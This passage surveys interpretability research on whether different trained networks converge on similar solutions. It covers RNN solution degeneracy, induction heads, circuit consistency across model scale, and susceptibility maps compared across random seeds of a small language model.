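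Ann Huang and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 recurrent networks for *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. Probably fewer patterns of activity work for a harder task, but many sets of weights can still produce each pattern. A wide range of temperatures similarly leaves a crab with fewer workable sets of conductances. Larger networks were more alike in their behaviour, dynamics and weights. Gurnee and colleagues suspected the opposite about universal neurons in larger language models, but the networks and measures were very different.

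### Language models

Modular addition gives researchers unusually strong control because they can check every input, change one setting at a time and train hundreds of networks with little compute. But the task has an exact mathematical structure that suits a compact solution, and most of the evidence comes from networks with one to four layers. Language has no such simple structure, so two language models may have more ways to differ.

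The best-known circuit in language models completes repeated phrases. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text and "the" appears again, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "cat". Attention layers are made up of units called heads, and the circuit uses two kinds. One kind records, at each token, which token came before it. The other, called an induction head, uses that record to find what followed "the" last time. Catherine Olsson and colleagues described these heads in 2022, and researchers have since found them in many models.

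Curt Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked several circuits during training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities these circuits support, and the kinds of attention head behind them, appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. A description of the algorithm's steps can therefore remain correct even when the heads that carry them out change during training. This is good evidence for weak universality, although the models belonged to one family and the tasks were simple.

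*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares four training runs of a model, each with a different random seed. The model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. The paper measures each head's susceptibility for many tokens in context. Susceptibility shows, roughly, whether small changes to the head that make the model worse overall also make it worse at predicting that token. Each token gets 16 numbers, one per head, and a program called UMAP plots the tokens so that those with similar numbers are close together.

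The picture is long and thin, with regions for the beginnings of words, the ends of words, numbers and repeated phrases. The region for repeated phrases separates from the rest as the induction circuit forms. Wang and colleagues also found a previously unnoticed structure that deals with spaces and line breaks. The pictures differed somewhat, but in all four seeds the same kinds of token tended to appear in the same places, and the overall structure developed very similarly.

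The similarity is weaker evidence of shared circuits than the pictures suggest. In the seed described in most detail, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation at the end of training, which alone makes the picture long and thin. All four models also learned from the same kind of text, so their heads could respond similarly to word endings without using the same steps to predict them. Earlier work on the same four models is more specific, because it used susceptibilities to identify the heads of the induction circuit in each seed. To find out whether the structure for spaces is also the same circuit each time, researchers would have to identify its heads in every seed and test the effect of removing them.
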